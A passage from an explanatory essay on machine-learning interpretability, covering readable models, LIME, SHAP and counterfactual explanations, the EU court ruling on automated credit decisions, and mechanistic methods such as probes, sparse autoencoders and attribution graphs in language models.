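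This supports Rudin's case for the decisions she cares about, but it doesn't guarantee a readable model every time. *Amazing Things* notes that data with a tiny Rashomon set is easy to construct. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones, and that the effect may be weaker where there is little noise. Recognizing a dog in a clear photograph is an example of a task with little noise.

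Equally accurate models can also give different results for the same person, so a readable model can show why the bank refused a loan applicant whom another model, just as accurate, would have approved.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems easier to defend, since it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for each system. It would also make organisations try interpretable methods. They have little commercial reason to do so, because a company can charge for every COMPAS score but could hardly charge for a list of three rules.

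### Where readability runs out

A single pixel or sound measurement has no meaning of its own, so a short list of rules about either would be useless. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head and throat to typical examples, then add up the weighted similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. However, a neural network still measures the similarity, so a viewer can see which parts matched but not why the network rated them as similar.

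A model can also be hard to check because it has too many parts, even if each part is readable. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. The additive pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a determined doctor could review in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues used the same method to predict hospital readmissions from thousands of facts about each patient, and it was as accurate as the best opaque method. Each graph is still easy to read, but a reviewer would have far more chances to miss a misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

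Even with a short model, people may not notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do but worse at detecting and correcting its large errors, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. This suggests that a loan officer given a formula may not catch bad scores during a working day. It is weaker evidence against having experts review a model before it is used, which is how the pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule.

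### Language models built to be readable

Nobody has reduced a capable language model to a scoring table, but researchers have tried to build language models whose internal steps are easier to follow. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) found that these models typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made small language models simpler by removing most of their connections. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest parameters to zero. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 remained. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could do the task alone. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall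 performance.

One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another registers its type, and a later step copies the type to the end of the text. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model made those mistakes.

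These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think the models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reported that they were still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

The circuits can also mislead. Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), mostly reproduced the main result, then ran the same search on the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 percent of the time. It had evidently put together a new mechanism from parts of the model instead of finding one that the model used. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training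 itself is promising.

Other designs take less compute to train but make less of the model readable. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each layer must pass information through a small number of active features, chosen from a large fixed set. Later steps can use only those features, so researchers who inspect them see part of the real calculation. At 1.3 billion parameters, training takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute as for an ordinary model of similar ability.

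The company Guide Labs has gone further in size with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before its output, the model has a layer that works like an additive model:

score for a word = contributions of labelled concepts + contributions of unlabelled concepts + remainder

Steerling-8B's developers labelled its training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as sports or sarcasm, and the model also learns concepts that have no label. A user can see how much each concept contributed to a word and increase or reduce that concept's influence. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests. Six older open models of similar size averaged about 58 percent, but they were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

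The two kinds of concept together account for about 88 percent of the size of the contributions, but the unlabelled ones still need interpreting. The concept layer holds only about 4 percent of the parameters. The rest of the network, which determines each concept's activity, is not readable in the same way. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, built models without training them. They had an AI agent write a small language model's parameters directly, test the result and revise it. The agent's best models were perfect on all 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, often with fewer than 200 parameters. To check that the models were understandable, the researchers had an AI system describe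 each one in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild it from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were perfect too, which shows that another AI system could use the descriptions but doesn't show that a person could.

The agent did less well with ordinary language. To judge whether a film review was favorable, it wrote 1,515 word patterns and a crude rule that reverses praise after a word like "not". This worked far better than always guessing the more common answer. But when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the agent's models did worse than always guessing the more common answer. The agent could translate a known procedure into parameters for sorting and multiplication, but nobody knows a complete procedure for understanding a sentence.

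## Do explanations of single decisions show how they were made?

An organisation that keeps an opaque model can still use a separate method to explain the model's decisions afterwards. Such a *post-hoc explanation* is *faithful* if it matches what produced the output. Rudin objected that an imitation of a model must sometimes be wrong, and that the people affected can't tell when. Researchers have since tested the most popular methods, proved limits on what some of them can show, and measured whether explanations help the people who read them.

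### Three ways to explain a refusal

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016. It is one of the two methods that researchers study most in credit scoring, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). It imitates the opaque model only in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain a refused loan, a program

1. makes many altered copies of the application, with a little more income here and a little less debt there;
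2. runs the bank's model on every copy and records the scores;
3. gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original;
4. fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to those scores;
5. reports the weights in the formula as the explanation.

The invented model from the discussion of disclosure shows what this achieves. With income and debt in thousands of dollars, it was

score = max(0, income − 2 × debt) − 1.5 × max(0, income − 60)

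An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 30. If the copies stay close to the original, LIME's explanation will be that each extra thousand of income adds one point and each extra thousand of debt subtracts two. Both statements are correct, but an applicant who relied on them would expect to score 60 with an income of 80. The model would again give 30, because above an income of 60 it subtracts more for income than it adds. The explanation also depends on how widely the copies vary. If they are weighted equally, have the same debt and are spread evenly over incomes from 20 to 80, the reported weight for income falls from 1 to about 0.6.

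**SHAP** (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a score among the inputs. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. Here the inputs are the players. For any group of inputs S, let v(S) be the model's average score when only the inputs in S are known and the rest are filled in from other people's applications. The share of input i is then

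φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i joins the group. The first is the share of all possible orders of joining in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes.

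Suppose a different loan model has two inputs and gives one applicant these scores:

| What is known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither input (the baseline) | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.7 |
| Debt only | 0.4 |
| Income and debt | 0.5 |

There are two possible orders, so each counts for half:

income: ½ × (0.7 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.4) = +0.15

debt: ½ × (0.4 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.15

The shares add up to zero, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. The applicant can see from them that, compared with other people in the bank's data, their income raised the score and their debt lowered it by the same amount. An applicant with no debts would learn from this that the bank's records are wrong.

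The applicant can't tell from the numbers what would happen if they earned a little more, what it would take to be accepted, or how the inputs work together. Income adds 0.2 on its own but only 0.1 once the debt is known, yet a model in which income always added 0.15 and debt always subtracted 0.15 would produce the same explanation. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the explanation also depends on the choice of baseline and on how a "known" input is defined. If the bank compared the applicant only with people it had accepted, the same income might count against them.

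The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares, although it has a faster method for models made of decision trees.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change that would have reversed the decision. A program tries altered applications on the model and reports a successful one that differs little from the original. A useful search doesn't alter things the applicant can't change, such as age. If the first model above accepts scores of 35 or more, the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 could be told "had your income been 55, you would have been accepted" or "had your debt been 7.5, you would have been accepted". Both are true, and anyone who can run the model can confirm them. The less specific statement "had your income been higher, you would have been accepted" is false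 for incomes above 70, where the score drops below 35 again.

Counterfactuals are therefore easy to check, but they contain little information. They don't show how much each input affected the decision, and most applications have many possible counterfactuals. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk notes that existing methods typically produce only a few, and that some of the best produce only one. Whoever designs the search decides which counterfactuals the applicant sees.

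### Tests of faithfulness

Explanations of an opaque model are hard to test because nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) got round this by changing what the model had learned. They examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until none remained. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. A map that depends on what a network has learned should look very different after either change.

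Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM drew nearly the same map for a trained network as for a random one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a learned model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. With Integrated Gradients, viewers could still make out the shape of a bird after much of the network had been randomized, even though the map's values were by then almost uncorrelated with the original ones. A map that shows the bird can therefore look convincing whether or not the network used the bird to make its decision.

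The tests also have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Even when a method passes, the test shows only that its map depends on the model in some way.

Researchers have also compared explanations with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four data sets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods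 agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words. On photographs divided into large patches, however, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to choose.

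Two explanations of the same decision can disagree and both be right. With the four-parameter loan formula, LIME would report the weight of income, w₁. SHAP would report w₁ multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. If w₁ is positive and the applicant earns less than average, LIME gives income a positive number and SHAP gives it a negative one. Both are faithful to the formula, because LIME describes the effect of earning more, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people. The danger is that a reader mistakes one for the other.

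Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how serious that mistake can be. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients share:

- *Completeness* means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, as +0.15 and −0.15 did.
- *Linearity* means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, the share of each input depends only on its own function.

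Someone who sees only the shares may need to work out how the model behaves near one applicant, for instance whether more income would raise or lower the score. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the shares can guarantee better results than guessing. A rule's worst-case false-positive rate is at least as high as the true-positive rate it guarantees.

The reason is visible in a model with one input. Completeness fixes that input's share as the score minus the average score. If the input is income, an applicant who scores 0.7 against an average of 0.5 gets a share of +0.2, whether the score is rising or falling at their level of income. For models with more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues construct pairs of models that give identical shares but behave in opposite ways near the applicant. They do this by adjusting how each model scores people who are very different from the applicant,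 since those people also affect the baseline.

The theorem assumes that the input in question varies continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with bends elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but a weighted sum does not, and SHAP works well on weighted sums. The theorem concerns guarantees across all models in the family, so it does not establish whether SHAP is misleading for the models people actually train.

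Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approval. They checked whether the shares could predict both which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to a given input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients were sometimes much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

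Their alternative is to test the model directly by running it many times with altered inputs. Their example assumes that the output can't change too abruptly. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect more than 90 percent of models that are sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms. For a loan model, that takes very little computing. Users must first decide what they want to know, a step that SHAP users often skip.

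Newer work has found a problem that even a faithful method can't remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their overall importance to a model can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and place every input in order. Income and the ratio of debt to income are typical examples of such inputs in lending. A bank that trains the same kind of model on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, may find income ranked first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets.

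Each ranking can accurately describe its own model. The models differ because several fit the data equally well, which is the Rashomon effect again. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each input's SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and ranking the inputs by these averages, which reduces reversals to under 1 percent and reports closely related inputs as ties. This is a sensible way to study the data, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models was used to decide their application.

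Readable models now allow a more direct test, because explanations can be compared with the model's true workings. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an additive model on health survey data from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They then applied LIME and SHAP as if the model were opaque. LIME's list of the ten most important inputs contained only about six of the true ten. The comparison covered importance across the whole model, so LIME may do better on single decisions, which it was designed to explain.

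These failures are all accidental, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Whether explanations help people judge advice

A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it. A good explanation should help the officer accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In most experiments, explanations make people more likely to accept correct advice but not more likely to reject wrong advice.

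In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but didn't help them reject wrong advice. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the technical specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, participants made no use of the warning. Agreement might well be a sign of accuracy in an ordinary system, but the experiment shows that people rely on it without knowing whether it is.

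Explanations in fluent prose have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o predicted whether students would pass a course and whether people earned more than a certain amount, and was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some of the 320 participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, but they made people follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

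People may also become more confident after reading an explanation without becoming more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 percent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. After they then read an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 percent, but their confidence had risen. Copying the AI's answer every time would have given them about 76 percent.

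Results from medicine are somewhat more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI system's help. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, rose from 79.9 percent with the AI's answer alone to 82.7 percent when it came with an explanation. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A similar study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased trust and confidence but not accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a saliency map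 raised it to 88.5 percent, a further gain that could easily be chance.

The experiments' results probably differ partly because people can check some explanations but not others. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which being able to check an explanation predicted reliance better than simply having one. A dermatologist told that a lesion has an irregular border can look at the border, but a loan officer told that debt contributed −0.15 has nothing to compare the number with, so it mostly makes the recommendation seem more authoritative.

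### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine makes certain decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about what this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling.

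The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither told the customer enough about the assessment nor properly justified withholding more. The Vienna court that had to enforce this decision asked the CJEU what information the firm had to provide. The CJEU's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

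The CJEU ruled that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A detailed description of every step isn't enough either, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

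An organisation can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its model a trade secret, and national laws may not make it a general rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The organisation must give the material it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. De Laat proposed a similar arrangement.

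The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. A bank that sent out LIME or SHAP results without checking them against its model would risk describing principles it hadn't applied. Counterfactuals carry less of this risk because the bank can confirm them by running the model. But applicants usually have no access to the model, so they can't tell a careful explanation from a careless one. The ruling gives the authorities a clear role in disputes over secrecy, but it is less clear about their role in checking whether explanations are true.

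Some legal scholars doubt that the right is worth having in this form. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes that reasons serve in law: improving decisions, helping people contest them, respecting the people involved as autonomous, and strengthening the authority of whoever decides. Officials take more care over decisions they must justify, but having another program explain a model's output afterwards doesn't improve the model's decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations to the people affected strengthen the decision-maker's authority but fail at the other three purposes, which makes them dangerous if they are unreliable.

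The user experiments support the warning about authority, but the conclusion about contesting decisions seems too strong. An applicant who learns that the bank counted a debt they have already repaid has grounds for a complaint, even if the explanation omits most of the calculation. A duty to explain can also influence the people who choose and build the model, because they will have to defend the reasons given for its decisions.

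### Dependence on experts

Pamuk objects that a correct counterfactual gives the state more control over people, though she accepts that it also helps them get what they want. Her example is software that estimates whether a child is at risk of harm at home. Suppose parents learned from such a system that they could keep their child by moving house or having mental health treatment. They would have little choice but to obey, without knowing why it mattered or whether the system was reliable, whereas they could at least argue with a human official.

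Methods such as LIME and SHAP reveal more about the model, but Pamuk thinks they shift people's dependence to whoever interprets the results. Most people can't interpret them, and government officials often can't either, so somebody has to select, simplify and translate them. The people who do this often work for the companies that built the system. They have interests of their own, and the public has no established way to hold them to account. Pamuk grants that experts can use these methods to find errors and bias, and that this is better than complete secrecy.

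The evidence on faithfulness strengthens her objection in one respect. People also depend on doctors and accountants, but those professions have agreed methods for much of their work. Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners mostly had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, so the public would depend on experts whose answers can depend on which method they choose.

The objection is weaker against explanations that people can test. If the bank let applicants change their details on a web page and see the new result, they could try many counterfactuals instead of relying on the one the bank selected. They would still have to trust that the page runs the real model, which an outside examiner could check. The bank might object that the page would make the model easier to game, and for some inputs it would be right. Such a tool would do little for the parents in Pamuk's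 example, because the state would still have the same power over them.

Pamuk proposes that governments justify whole systems instead of single decisions. They would explain in ordinary language why they set up the system, what they told it to optimise, and who gains and loses from it, so that citizens could judge it by political standards. This would address questions that no explanation of a single case can settle. Citizens would depend less on experts, but would still need them to measure who gains and loses. Justifying the whole system also wouldn't help the applicant whose income the bank mistyped.

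## Can researchers read the inside of a large neural network?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches only run a model on altered inputs. With white-box access, researchers can also record the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, and change them to see what happens. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from these numbers how a model operates.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called *activations*, often several thousand, which every layer reads and adds to. Activations are different for every text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

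Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from one token's list to another's. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons and works on one token's list at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and passes it through a simple function, much like the step a = max(0, income − 2 × debt) in the invented loan model. The larger the result, the more strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers back to the list.

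### Probes

A *linear probe* is a small model that reads one fact from the activations. To build a probe for requests for medical advice, researchers collect many requests, label each one as medical or not, run the language model on them and record the activations at one layer. They then fit the formula

probability = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations and w is a list of learned weights. The expression w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. This is the loan formula with activations in place of income and debt. If the list held only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1, the total would be 1.5 and the probability 82 percent.

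A probe that works on new texts shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A loan model's activations might reveal an applicant's age because age correlates with income, even if age doesn't affect the score. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations in the direction of w and seeing whether the output changes. Training a probe requires labeled examples, so researchers can only build probes for things they have already thought of.

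### Sparse autoencoders

To find out what a model represents without choosing the topics in advance, researchers need a way to divide its activations into meaningful parts. Individual activations may not be meaningful, because a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. This is called *superposition*.

Suppose, for example, that a network stores three concepts in two activations, using the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying them by each pattern and adding the products gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later step can pick out the right concept by ignoring negative scores. If all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none is, so this method works only if few concepts occur together. The first activation is also hard to interpret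 alone, because it rises with the first concept and falls with the other two.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover the concepts. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of *features* f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

f = max(0, W x + b)

x̂ = D f + d

Here W, b, D and d are learned parameters, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training minimises

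loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by a coefficient, λ. Suppose a feature with strength 2 lowers the reconstruction error by 0.5. When λ is 0.1, the feature adds only 0.2 to the penalty, so including it lowers the total. When λ is 0.3, it adds 0.6, so training weakens or removes it. Researchers choose λ, so they, not the model, determine how many features appear at once.

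The features have no names, so researchers or their AI systems read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it, such as "Texas" or "polite refusal".

### Tracing one answer

A list of labelled features doesn't show how they produce an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For example, the model correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or memorised the whole association.

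The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). It uses a relative of the autoencoder called a *transcoder*, which predicts what the neurons will add to the activations instead of rebuilding the activations. The training loss again combines an error with a sparsity penalty. The researchers replaced Haiku's neurons with the transcoder's 30 million features. The resulting "replacement model" had an average of 235 active features per token. Wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong, they added a correction, called an error node, so that the output matched Haiku's exactly.

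They could then compute how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

The features and their contributions form an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program therefore removed the parts with little influence on the output, and the researchers grouped features with related meanings by hand.

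In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital. Both sets of features together led to "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step path through Texas.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, since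 a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

Other graphs revealed steps that could not be inferred from the text. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made it end that line with "habit" instead. Such planned words appeared in about half the poems examined.

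### What the graphs leave out

The Haiku transcoder's normalised reconstruction error averaged 21.7 percent across layers, so its features leave out roughly a fifth of what the neurons do, and nobody can interpret that part. Ameisen and colleagues also graphed a smaller, 18-layer model. In one representative graph, they could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. Trimming a graph to a readable size typically removes another 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

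The graphs also don't explain attention. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. When Haiku had to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the graph attributed the answer "B" mainly to a feature that marks the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step that most needs explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs.

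Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They warn that a safety audit with these tools could easily miss a dangerous computation, so an audit that found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Whether neurons need untangling

Autoencoders and transcoders would matter less if people could read neurons directly, but for years most researchers believed this was impossible. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Researchers usually explained such mixtures by superposition.

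Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped find the first published example of superposition but now thinks it was a misreading. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audits treated each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

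Cammarata argues that most of the apparent mixtures are related meanings that grew out of one another during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated. The 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the figure a rough pointer.

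In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a second AI system used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to.

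Earlier work mostly asked which inputs make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, measured what the neuron adds to the model's activations when it fires. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the name John in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper, even though one topic is computing and the other is religion. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

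The two results support each other, though they measure different quantities. Cammarata's 90 percent is a share of neuron poles, while the 1 percent is a share of the times neurons fired. The older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs can also still hold, since the John neuron does this.

Evidence is mixed on whether neurons are as convenient as learned features. Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on their measures of accuracy and readability. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from MLP neurons need no more parts than those built from autoencoder features. One clear advantage of neurons is that they are parts of the original model, so researchers don't have to worry that a substitute works differently.

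The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, points to a difficulty that would remain even if every neuron were readable. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to read the neurons the largest model needs for a single token. The reply doesn't test the 90 percent claim.

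Both sides may be partly right about superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the lists of activations that pass between layers, which have to carry a lot of information in limited space, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, researchers could read the neurons but would still need to untangle the lists.

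### Simple tools that do better

Autoencoders have done worse than a simpler method on a task where their readable features should have helped. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that use an autoencoder's features with plain logistic regression probes on the original activations, across 113 data sets. Readable features were expected to help most under difficult conditions, but averaged over the data sets, the autoencoder probes did worse under every condition. The plain probes also provided many of the same insights into what the model had learned.

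That result could have been due to messy labels, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) removed this doubt by generating artificial activations from known features. Plain probes scored 0.974 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, while the best autoencoder scored about 0.88. The probes were trained on the right answers, but the gap shows that the autoencoders failed to isolate features known to be present.

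These comparisons count against using autoencoders as detectors. They are less relevant to exploration, where researchers have no labels because they don't yet know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a simple probe may be enough to test a hypothesis, but argue that coming up with the hypothesis is often harder. For example, someone had to suspect that Haiku plans its rhymes before anyone could build a probe for planned rhymes.

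### Several accounts of one network

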